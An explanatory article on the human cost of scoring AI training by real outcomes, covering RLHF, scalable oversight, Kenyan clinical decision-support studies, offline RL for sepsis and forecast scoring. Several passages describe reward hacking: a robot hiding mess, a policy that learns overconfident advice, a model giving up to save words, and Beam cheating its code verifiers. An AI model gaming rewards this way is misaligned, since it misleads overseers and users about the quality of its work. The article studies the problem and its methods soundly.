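# Can AI be trained on real-world outcomes when judging them takes so much human work?

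## Approval, outcomes and the cost of judging them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers call the program being trained the *policy*, because it is in effect a rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first action to the point where it is scored. Rewards are easy to determine for a chess program, because the rules of chess establish who won. No such rules establish whether a language model gave good advice about a sick child or a pension, so someone or something has to judge how good the advice was.

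Chatbots have usually been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers based on people's opinions of them. People normally give those opinions before anyone has acted on the answer, so the opinions don't reflect what happens next. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, have called for rewards that come from the environment, which could take these consequences into account. But consequences are slow to appear and noisy, and often need a person to judge them, while training requires millions of scores.

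### How opinions become a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the standard form of RLHF for language models. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and was not much good at doing what users asked. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

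1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt and the contractors ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. A single human judgement of this kind is a *label*. The team then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
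3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushed the policy towards higher scores.

The third step used no human labelling. Once a reward model exists, it can score as many answers as the computers can produce, which is the method's economic appeal.

The second step needs a way to turn "I prefer A" into numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula that statisticians had worked out in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

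P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives to A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

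Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula fits the labels. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice, so confident mistakes are penalized most. If the person picks A, the penalty is about 0.1 when the formula gave A a 90% probability and about 2.3 when it gave A 10%. The formula doesn't account for why the person preferred A or whether A turned out to be right.

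The training worked well by its own standard. Contractors preferred the answers of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But success was measured mainly by contractors' opinions, the same kind of judgment the training had optimised for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

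### Advice that pleases today

Suppose a woman with $20,000 in savings asks an AI model where to invest. It recommends putting everything into one fast-rising technology share and gives a clear, confident explanation. She gives the answer five stars. A year later the share has fallen by 40%, leaving her with $12,000.

The *outcome* is what happens in the world because of the AI's action, in this case a loss of $8,000. Her five stars were *approval*, a person's opinion of an action before anyone knows its outcome. If she had rated the advice after the year was up, her rating would have been hindsight feedback. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome one cares about. For example, the company behind the model might count how many clients follow the advice or how many renew their subscriptions. Approval also becomes a proxy when someone trains on it in the hope of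 getting good investments. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the method's reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

A proxy can track the outcome well until a system is trained to maximize it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the robot's success might rise and fall with the amount of bleach it uses, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Raising the reward without serving the purpose it stands for is called *reward hacking*. In the savings example, a policy trained on star ratings could learn to sound certain and avoid mentioning risk.

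A team at Reflection AI wanted a model that reached its answers in less text, so they penalised length. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, described the risk to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. He said that if engineers apply the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer words than working.

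Outcomes are flawed too, because foolish advice in a good year can earn more than sound advice in a bad one. Suppose one style of advice earns 6% a year on average and another earns 4%, with individual results scattered around those averages by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each style needs about 450 clients for the gap to reach two standard errors, a modest threshold. Even that figure is optimistic, because it treats the clients' results as independent when people who invest in the same year are exposed to the same market.

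### Goals too expensive to check

The worry that outcomes take too much work to judge is about a decade old. Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems related to accidents in AI systems. In one, which they named *scalable oversight*, a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but "it is too expensive to do so frequently".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an office-cleaning robot that should throw out candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The robot could settle hard cases by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. Ideally, the designer would reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours, but no one has time to do that for each training example. The designer therefore uses quicker signals, such as whether the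 user looks pleased on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides a mess under the rug can pass both checks.

Even approval based on hours of inspection is an opinion, though a much better-informed one. The inspection would probably turn up the phone in the trash, but not the document that somebody needs three months later. As approval gets more careful, it takes more human work and comes closer to measuring the outcome, but it never fully measures it.

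Amodei and colleagues proposed a setting in which only a small fraction of episodes are scored with a reward, but the policy still has to do well on all of them. A crude approach is to train only on the scored episodes, which makes learning very slow. A better approach is to train a predictor on the scored episodes and use it to estimate the rewards for the rest.

A year later, Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei, showed how far this could go on simple simulated tasks. They called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The reward model learned from those choices while the policy trained on its scores, and people kept comparing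 new clips throughout.

For a set of simulated robots, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, even though nobody had a formula for a good backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. The team calculated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

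Those figures date from 2017 and come from tasks that are unusually easy to judge. A backflip takes moments and the clip shows whether it worked, so approval and outcome nearly coincide, and nobody has to wait a year or look anything up. Even in these tasks, labels went out of date as the policy's behavior changed. When the team collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

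### The sceptic's case

Move from backflips to investment advice, and a sceptic can argue that training on real outcomes will never be affordable:

1. The quality of an action lies in its consequences.
2. Training needs scores for a very large number of episodes.
3. Only people, or long observation, can score the consequences of open-ended actions.
4. So human effort grows along with training, until no one can pay for it.

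*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes, for argument's sake, that better techniques will let people work out whether any given action of a very powerful model is acceptable. Even then, judging every action in training would cost too much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that on hard tasks, people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time. If so, paying for longer reviews doesn't guarantee that they will be correct.

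Yet each premise is open to dispute, starting with the first. A doctor who follows the best evidence and loses the patient has not necessarily done anything wrong, and a reward based only on the result would penalize good practice when luck was bad. For some tasks, such as writing a bedtime story to please a child, the reader's opinion is also most of the outcome.

The second premise depends on how much a learner gains from each episode, which varies between methods, and it doesn't specify who does the scoring. The third premise seems the weakest as worded, because a machine can check the results of some open-ended work. A test suite can run a program in seconds and return a *verifiable reward*, meaning one that an automatic check computes. Other results appear in records that people already keep, such as share prices. A developer can also use an *AI grader*, a language model that scores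 another model's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as a rapidly spreading solution with a known weakness: cheap judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

The conclusion follows only if people must judge a fixed share of the episodes. RLHF already avoids this, because a reward model trained on 33,000 ranked prompts can score any number of later answers. However, the reward model predicts approval. If the contractors liked confident stock tips, a hundred million of its scores will favour them too.

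### Counting the hours

A simple identity makes the dispute easier to pin down:

human hours = set-up hours + (episodes × share judged by a person × hours per judgement)

Waiting time needs to be counted separately from labour, because tracking a share price for a year takes almost no labour but can still delay training by a year.

Counting only the comparisons would miss most of the work of setting up and supervising the labelling. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers made comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group of labellers. They built a website to collect the data and held office hours and occasional video calls. They also drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to check that people were judging alike.

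The number of episodes has also risen sharply. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the GPU-hours (hours of computing on one chip) used for reinforcement learning with those used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning run included over 100 million attempts in four weeks, on about 10,500 GPUs.

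If a person had spent one minute reviewing each attempt, the 100 million attempts would have taken about 1.7 million hours, or some 830 working years at 2,000 hours a year. To keep up with the four-week run, Reflection AI would have needed around 10,400 full-time reviewers, almost one for every GPU.

The total varies greatly with the other two terms, as a few variations on the same 100 million attempts show. Four seconds is roughly how long each of the 2017 clip comparisons took, and three hours is one reading of the "few hours" of inspection in the cleaning-robot example.

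| Share judged by a person | Time per judgement | Human hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 seconds | 111,000 | 56 |
| All | 1 minute | 1.7 million | 830 |
| All | 3 hours | 300 million | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 minute | 17,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 minute | 1,700 | under 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 hours | 300,000 | 150 |

One person can judge one attempt in a thousand at a minute each, but judging the same sample properly, at three hours each, takes 150 people a year. Sampling saves a lot of work, but careful judgement can cancel out most of that saving.

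Reflection AI avoided the problem on its software tasks by choosing work that a machine could check. Automatic verifiers scored each attempt, and an AI judge then checked the passing attempts for signs of cheating, such as answers written directly into the code. Flagged attempts got no credit for correctness. The company had to keep revising the judge's criteria during training, as the model found new ways to cheat.

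This means people don't have to score individual episodes, but it moves much of the work into set-up. Reflection AI gathered several million candidate tasks across all its subjects and filtered them down to nearly one million, or roughly a hundred attempts per task. Spending one hour of human attention on each task in the final set would have taken about 500 working years. For software, the company used AI agents to build and audit tasks, and it found that tasks from outside vendors were good but expensive. The verifiers measured whether code passed its tests, a result available within the run, and nobody had to find out whether the software was still serving its users a year later.

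The wait for outcomes is harder to reduce. During Beam's training, the policy learned from text generated by a version of itself that was, on average, only five updates old. A reward for last year's investment advice would be for the output of a policy that had long since changed, much as the early Pong labels were. A company could advise a million clients at once and see all the results after a year. But if the policy has to learn from each round of results before trying something better, ten rounds would still take ten years, however many clients there are.

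## Medical advice: finding out whether patients got better

Medical outcomes are hard to use for training an AI that gives medical advice, even though they are often known sooner than investment returns. Most people who visit a clinic feel better or worse within days, and hospitals record who survives. But most clinic patients recover whatever advice their clinician gets, so detecting a modest benefit can take tens of thousands of patients. Hospital records contain many outcomes, but only under the treatments that doctors chose, which may not be the ones an AI would have chosen.

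### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as interns. In early 2025, Penda gave about half of its officers a tool called AI Consult. The officers still make every decision, but as they type up a visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

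*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared 57 officers who had the decision-support tool with 49 who didn't. The team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the work. Nobody trained GPT-4o on the results, but the study indicates roughly what it would take to base a training reward on real patients' outcomes.

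To judge the quality of care, OpenAI selected 108 physicians from around the world, including 29 from Kenya. The physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits, about one in seven, without knowing which officers had the tool. For each visit, a physician read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and scored four aspects of the care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

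By these ratings, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 56.6% to 49.4%.

The ratings measure approval, although it comes from experts who took some care. The physicians saw what the officer wrote down but not what happened to the patient afterwards. They also disagreed a lot, despite video training, worked examples of each score and frequent office hours. Two physicians rated the same visit in 1,387 cases, and their treatment scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time. On whether the treatment contained any error, their agreement was only 22% of the way from chance to perfect.

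Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits to ask how they felt. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. About 60% of patients had no recorded answer, so those who did answer may not be typical.

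Even the patients' behaviour partly reflected whether they approved of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who got medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones). The researchers suggest that patients cared whether they felt their need for medicine had been met, justified or not. An AI rewarded when patients don't seek care elsewhere could learn to recommend antibiotics they don't need.

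### Why the AI graders saw a bigger improvement

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits using the physicians' form. The models were cheap enough to run that they could rate every visit instead of a sample. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors and o3's showed 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Yet both models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other.

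One possible explanation, which Korom and colleagues raise themselves, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). AI Consult is itself a language model that reads notes, so officers who edit their notes until the red warning goes away may produce notes that other language models also rate highly.

Penda's managers gave officers good reason to aim for fewer warnings by telling each one what share of their visits ended with a red warning still in place, and how they ranked against their colleagues. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Notes written with the tool also got longer, reaching about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 without it.

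So the officers were learning from the AI's approval, and the AI wasn't being trained on their results. The officers probably learned some real medicine, since the physicians found fewer errors too. The extra gain that appeared only in the AI graders' ratings is harder to interpret. Statistical methods can correct those ratings using a smaller set of human ratings, but this would bring the estimate closer to the physicians' opinion and still wouldn't measure the patients' health.

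### A trial that followed patients more closely

A second team tried to measure outcomes properly in a trial at all 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and tried again every day if someone didn't answer. They lost track of only 90 patients.

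The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Some of these require human judgment, so the outcome still depended partly on expert opinion, though that opinion was formed after the event. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six independently reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve through discussion.

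Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference may have changed direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and only 401 saw one without it.

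The effect was again clearer in the experts' ratings. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans significantly higher in the AI group.

Better-rated care might not show up in the outcomes partly because about 98% of the patients avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little to improve. Officers also didn't always act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The outcomes therefore reflect the officers' choices as well as the AI's.

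Two weeks may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said that without AI Consult, she would have missed a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. If she had sent the infant home, a phone call two weeks later might not have revealed anything wrong.

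### How many patients it would take

Suppose the half-point difference in the first study was real. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to detect it:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients not feeling better, 0.043 and 0.038. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The calculation is 7.84 × 0.0777 / 0.000025, or about 24,400 patients per group. Only about 4,500 patients per group answered in the seven weeks that Korom and colleagues used for their main analysis.

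The required sample is larger still, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this. With the same multiplier and the first study's response rate, Penda would need about 190,000 visits, roughly a year's worth at that study's pace. If each completed call took five minutes, the calls alone would take about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person.

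Measuring approval takes far fewer visits. Before making the same allowance, about 750 rated visits per group would be enough to detect the fall in treatment errors, a thirtieth of the number needed for the patients' own reports. This is a practical reason to train on expert opinion, even when everyone would prefer to train on outcomes.

The most serious outcomes are the hardest to study because they are rare. In the randomised trial, 31 patients died or went to hospital, 17 in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it. Simulations indicated that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial.

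### Why one comparison is not a training signal

All this work would answer one question about one fixed version of AI Consult. Training has to improve the policy through many changes, most of them small, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of patients needed. If a policy reached the half-point gain in ten equal steps, confirming the first step would take about 2.6 million patients per group.

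Reinforcement learning can act on weak evidence without confirming every step, because the errors partly cancel out over many updates. But each patient provides very little evidence. Whether someone feels better varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, 40 times the half-point difference the training is meant to detect.

It's also unclear which advice helped. Officers with AI Consult received 155,450 responses from the model over 20,589 visits, between seven and eight per visit, but a phone call the next week gives only one answer about the whole visit. The algorithm would have to work out from many visits which responses helped, a problem called credit assignment.

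Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would take about 250 years to supply the 100 million attempts that Reflection AI used to train Beam in four weeks. A model also can't experiment as freely in medicine, because learning by trial and error means giving some patients worse advice.

### Learning from patients already treated

Hospitals have recorded treatments and deaths for decades, so researchers could train a treatment policy on those records without trying treatments on patients. This method is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described a well-known example, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*.

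Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), but they often disagree about the doses. Komorowski and colleagues built their dosing policy in four steps, using records from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods and grouped similar sets of measurements into 750 *states*. A state is a rough description of how ill the patient is.
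2. They defined 25 possible treatments, by combining five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors.
3. They counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, ignoring any transition that they saw fewer than five times.
4. They gave a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. An algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state.

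The last step works backwards from the outcomes. Suppose that in one state, patients survive 90% of the time with a high dose and 80% with a low dose. The high dose is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points and the low dose is worth 60, so the policy picks the high dose and the state is worth 80. An earlier treatment that tends to bring patients into this state gets most of that value, so a single reward at the end can guide decisions made days before. The team multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each period, so late deaths counted almost as much as early ones.

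Nobody had to score an episode, because the hospital already knew which patients had died and the reward did not depend on a doctor's opinion of the treatment. This is a good counterexample to the idea that scoring open-ended actions always requires new human work.

Komorowski and colleagues then estimated how the policy would perform on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, this time using deaths in hospital as the outcome. On the scale from −100 to +100, they valued the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI's at 84.5. The AI would have given more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors did. Deaths were lowest among patients who received doses close to its recommendations.

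But no doctor had treated those patients on the AI's advice, so the 84.5 figure is an estimate of what would have happened if one had.

### Importance weighting

The estimate uses *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. Suppose doctors give a high dose to 25 out of 100 similar patients and a low dose to the other 75, and a new policy would give everyone the high dose. The estimate counts each high-dose patient four times and ignores the rest, so that the 25 patients represent all 100.

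For one decision, the weight is:

weight = probability that the new policy picks the treatment / probability that doctors pick it

In the example, the weight is 1 / 0.25 = 4 for the high dose and 0 / 0.75 = 0 for the low dose. When a patient's care involves several decisions, the method multiplies the weights together. The value of the new policy is then the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

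Multiplying makes the method fragile, because a single zero removes the patient from the estimate. If the new policy matches doctors on 70% of decisions, and the matches are independent, then after ten decisions 2.8% of patients (0.7¹⁰) will have been treated entirely as it advises. The AI Clinician could face up to 18 decisions per patient, one every four hours for 72 hours. The table shows how many of the 79,073 test patients would be left at different rates of agreement.

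| Agreement on each decision | Patients left after 10 decisions | Patients left after 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27,600 (35%) | 11,900 (15%) |
| 70% | 2,200 (2.8%) | 130 (0.16%) |
| 50% | 77 (0.1%) | fewer than 1 |

Agreement at one decision isn't independent of agreement at the next. A patient who needs no vasopressor now may well need none four hours later, so more patients will match than the table suggests. But Komorowski and colleagues found that doctors gave close to the AI Clinician's recommended vasopressor dose only 58% of the time, and close to its recommended amount of fluid only 36% of the time.

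To avoid weights of zero, the team evaluated a softened version of the policy, which picked the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but those whose doctors departed from the recommendation count for very little. If doctors gave a particular one of the other treatments half the time, and the softened policy spread its 1% evenly, a single disagreement would multiply the patient's weight by about 0.0008. Most of the result still comes from patients whose treatment matched the recommendations, and if there are few of them, it can depend on whether a handful survived.

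The more a policy improves on doctors' decisions, the more it has to differ from them, and the fewer past patients were treated the way it recommends. That leaves less evidence of whether it works. Komorowski and colleagues limited the problem by only allowing treatments that doctors had often used for patients in the same state. This is safer, but it also rules out better treatments that doctors rarely try.

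### Confounding

A larger set of records would help where evidence is scarce, but it would not fix *confounding*, which happens when something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome. In intensive care, the obvious example is how ill the patient is, because doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are more likely to die.

A hypothetical drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both mild and severe cases. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

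| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild cases | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 1,000 severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 336 of 1,000 (34%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The drug helped both groups, but overall, patients who got it died almost twice as often as those who didn't. A policy trained on the overall figures in the bottom row would learn never to use the drug.

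Importance weighting can fix this if the records show who was severely ill. One in five mild cases got the drug, so each of those treated cases counts five times, while each treated severe case counts 1.25 times. The estimated death rate if everyone took the drug is then (16 × 5 + 320 × 1.25) / 2,000, or 24%. The same calculation gives 30% if no one took it, so the drug correctly appears better. But if the doctor judged severity from the patient's grey skin and never wrote it down, the records show only that half the patients got the drug. Every patient then gets a weight of two, and the drug again wrongly appears worse than going without it.

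Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, discusses a real case of this kind. Patients died more often if, when they started vasopressin, they were already on higher doses of another drug that raises blood pressure or had more lactate in their blood. Rimawi attributes this to how severe their sepsis was by then, not to the exact timing of the vasopressin.

Komorowski and colleagues had to deal with one form of confounding before they could train their algorithm. When doctors decide that further treatment is futile, they stop the vasopressors and the patient soon dies. An algorithm could mistake the decision to stop for the cause of death. The team therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. This exclusion makes sense, but it uses the outcome to decide which patients to include,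 and it could also remove patients whose doctors had stopped the drug too soon.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues soon questioned the paper's central claim in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019). The original team published more details of its method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and said the work linked intensive care and machine learning, "two very different academic communities".

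The 2018 results already showed some of the uncertainty. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models and chose the one with the best worst-case estimate. This favours lucky candidates as well as good ones, although they then tested their choice on data from separate hospitals. They also checked how much the result depended on their description of what doctors normally do. They tried 500 descriptions, and the AI was clearly ahead, with no overlap between its margin of error and the doctors', in only 66% of them.

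### When to start vasopressin

A more recent project used a policy for a much simpler decision. In septic shock, a form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add vasopressin. Guidelines give little help on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The policy only had to choose, every hour, whether to start vasopressin.

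The reward used to train the policy combined deaths in hospital with short-term measures such as blood pressure and lactate, which are available long before anyone knows whether the patient will survive. The team tested the policy on records from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. When doctors did what the policy advised, the odds of death were 19% lower (confidence interval 9% to 27%).

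Even with only two options, the policy and the doctors rarely agreed exactly. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both started vasopressin, they started it in the same hour for only 14%. The policy would also treat most of the patients whom doctors chose not to treat, so the records contain relatively few examples of such patients being treated.

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked carefully for confounding. They calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the result. It was 1.46, meaning that a factor could do so if, after everything the team had adjusted for, it was linked to both following the advice and dying by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. That isn't an especially strong link in intensive care, where the source of the infection and how quickly doctors get it under control can matter a great deal, and the team had no data on either.

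The team also ran tests that should show no effect if the method is sound, such as whether following the advice predicted dying in an odd-numbered hour instead of an even-numbered one. These tests showed no effect. But the link with survival was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or gave every part of the reward equal weight. This sensitivity to analysis choices would concern a doctor using the advice to choose a drug.

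Other clinicians were cautious. The Bottom Line's review, *OVISS*, points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not shown a significant reduction in deaths. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies, describes the benefit as "above expectations, warranting caution". It compares the result with pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the risk of death was 5% lower, with a margin of error from 13% lower to 4% higher.

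The gap is smaller than it looks because odds exaggerate differences in risk when deaths are common. Here, 19% lower odds correspond to very roughly 10% lower risk, which is within the range of the pooled trials. The trials also tested whether the drug helps, while Kalimouttou and colleagues studied when to start it. Both they and *ABC'S of AI* cite earlier evidence that patients with less severe shock may benefit more. The policy could be right, but the records aren't enough to establish that. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

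### Trying the advice on new patients

Both sepsis teams said their policies needed testing in clinical trials. Some researchers have instead studied how doctors respond to AI advice about sepsis. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the treatments that critical care physicians chose for patient cases with experts' scores for each option. This avoids any risk to patients, but it goes back to measuring experts' approval instead of patients' outcomes.

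The VASSPR trial in Utah and Idaho comes closer to testing the vasopressin advice on real patients, although it doesn't use the AI. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in their *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*. At thirteen hospitals, nurses alternate each month between adding vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from either threshold when a patient needs something different.

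Every hospital uses both rules and started with one chosen at random, so sicker patients shouldn't end up systematically under one of them. The trial also produces evidence about early treatment, since ordinary practice provides little of it. Scoring the main outcome, death within 28 days, takes hardly any human judgement because the team gets it from hospital systems and official death records.

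The investigators still planned to enrol about 2,050 patients, over 18 months at the first hospital and 14 months at the others, to compare two values of one threshold. That many patients would be enough to detect a fall in the death rate from 33% to 27.6%. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point, as in the Nairobi phone calls, would take about 138,000 patients per group by the same standard formula.

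## Forecasts: rewards that arrive when events happen

Forecasts are much easier to score than medical decisions. The weather in Dallas will be the same whatever a language model predicts, so one temperature reading is enough to score a thousand different forecasts. A patient, though, can follow only one course of treatment at a time, so each recovery or death is evidence about one set of decisions. Bad forecasts also harm nobody unless people act on them, and someone usually publishes the result anyway.

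Training a model to forecast takes five steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes a question with a definite answer, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on April 18 will be 84–85°F.
2. The policy receives information, usually news articles, from before a cut-off date.
3. It reasons about the question and states a probability, such as 30%.
4. The date passes, and a person or a program records the answer. Forecasters call this *resolution*.
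5. A formula turns the probability and the answer into a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy.

Most researchers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. If a model's training data ends in June 2024, it doesn't include the result of an election in November 2024. Researchers can withhold that result, ask the model for a forecast and calculate the reward immediately. But the supply of such events is limited, and Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that the latest models have fewer left to train on because their training data covers more of the past.

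### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual reward is based on the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%. The table shows how different forecasts would score.

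| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the best score on average, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from randomness that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is a penalty for forecasting anything other than p.

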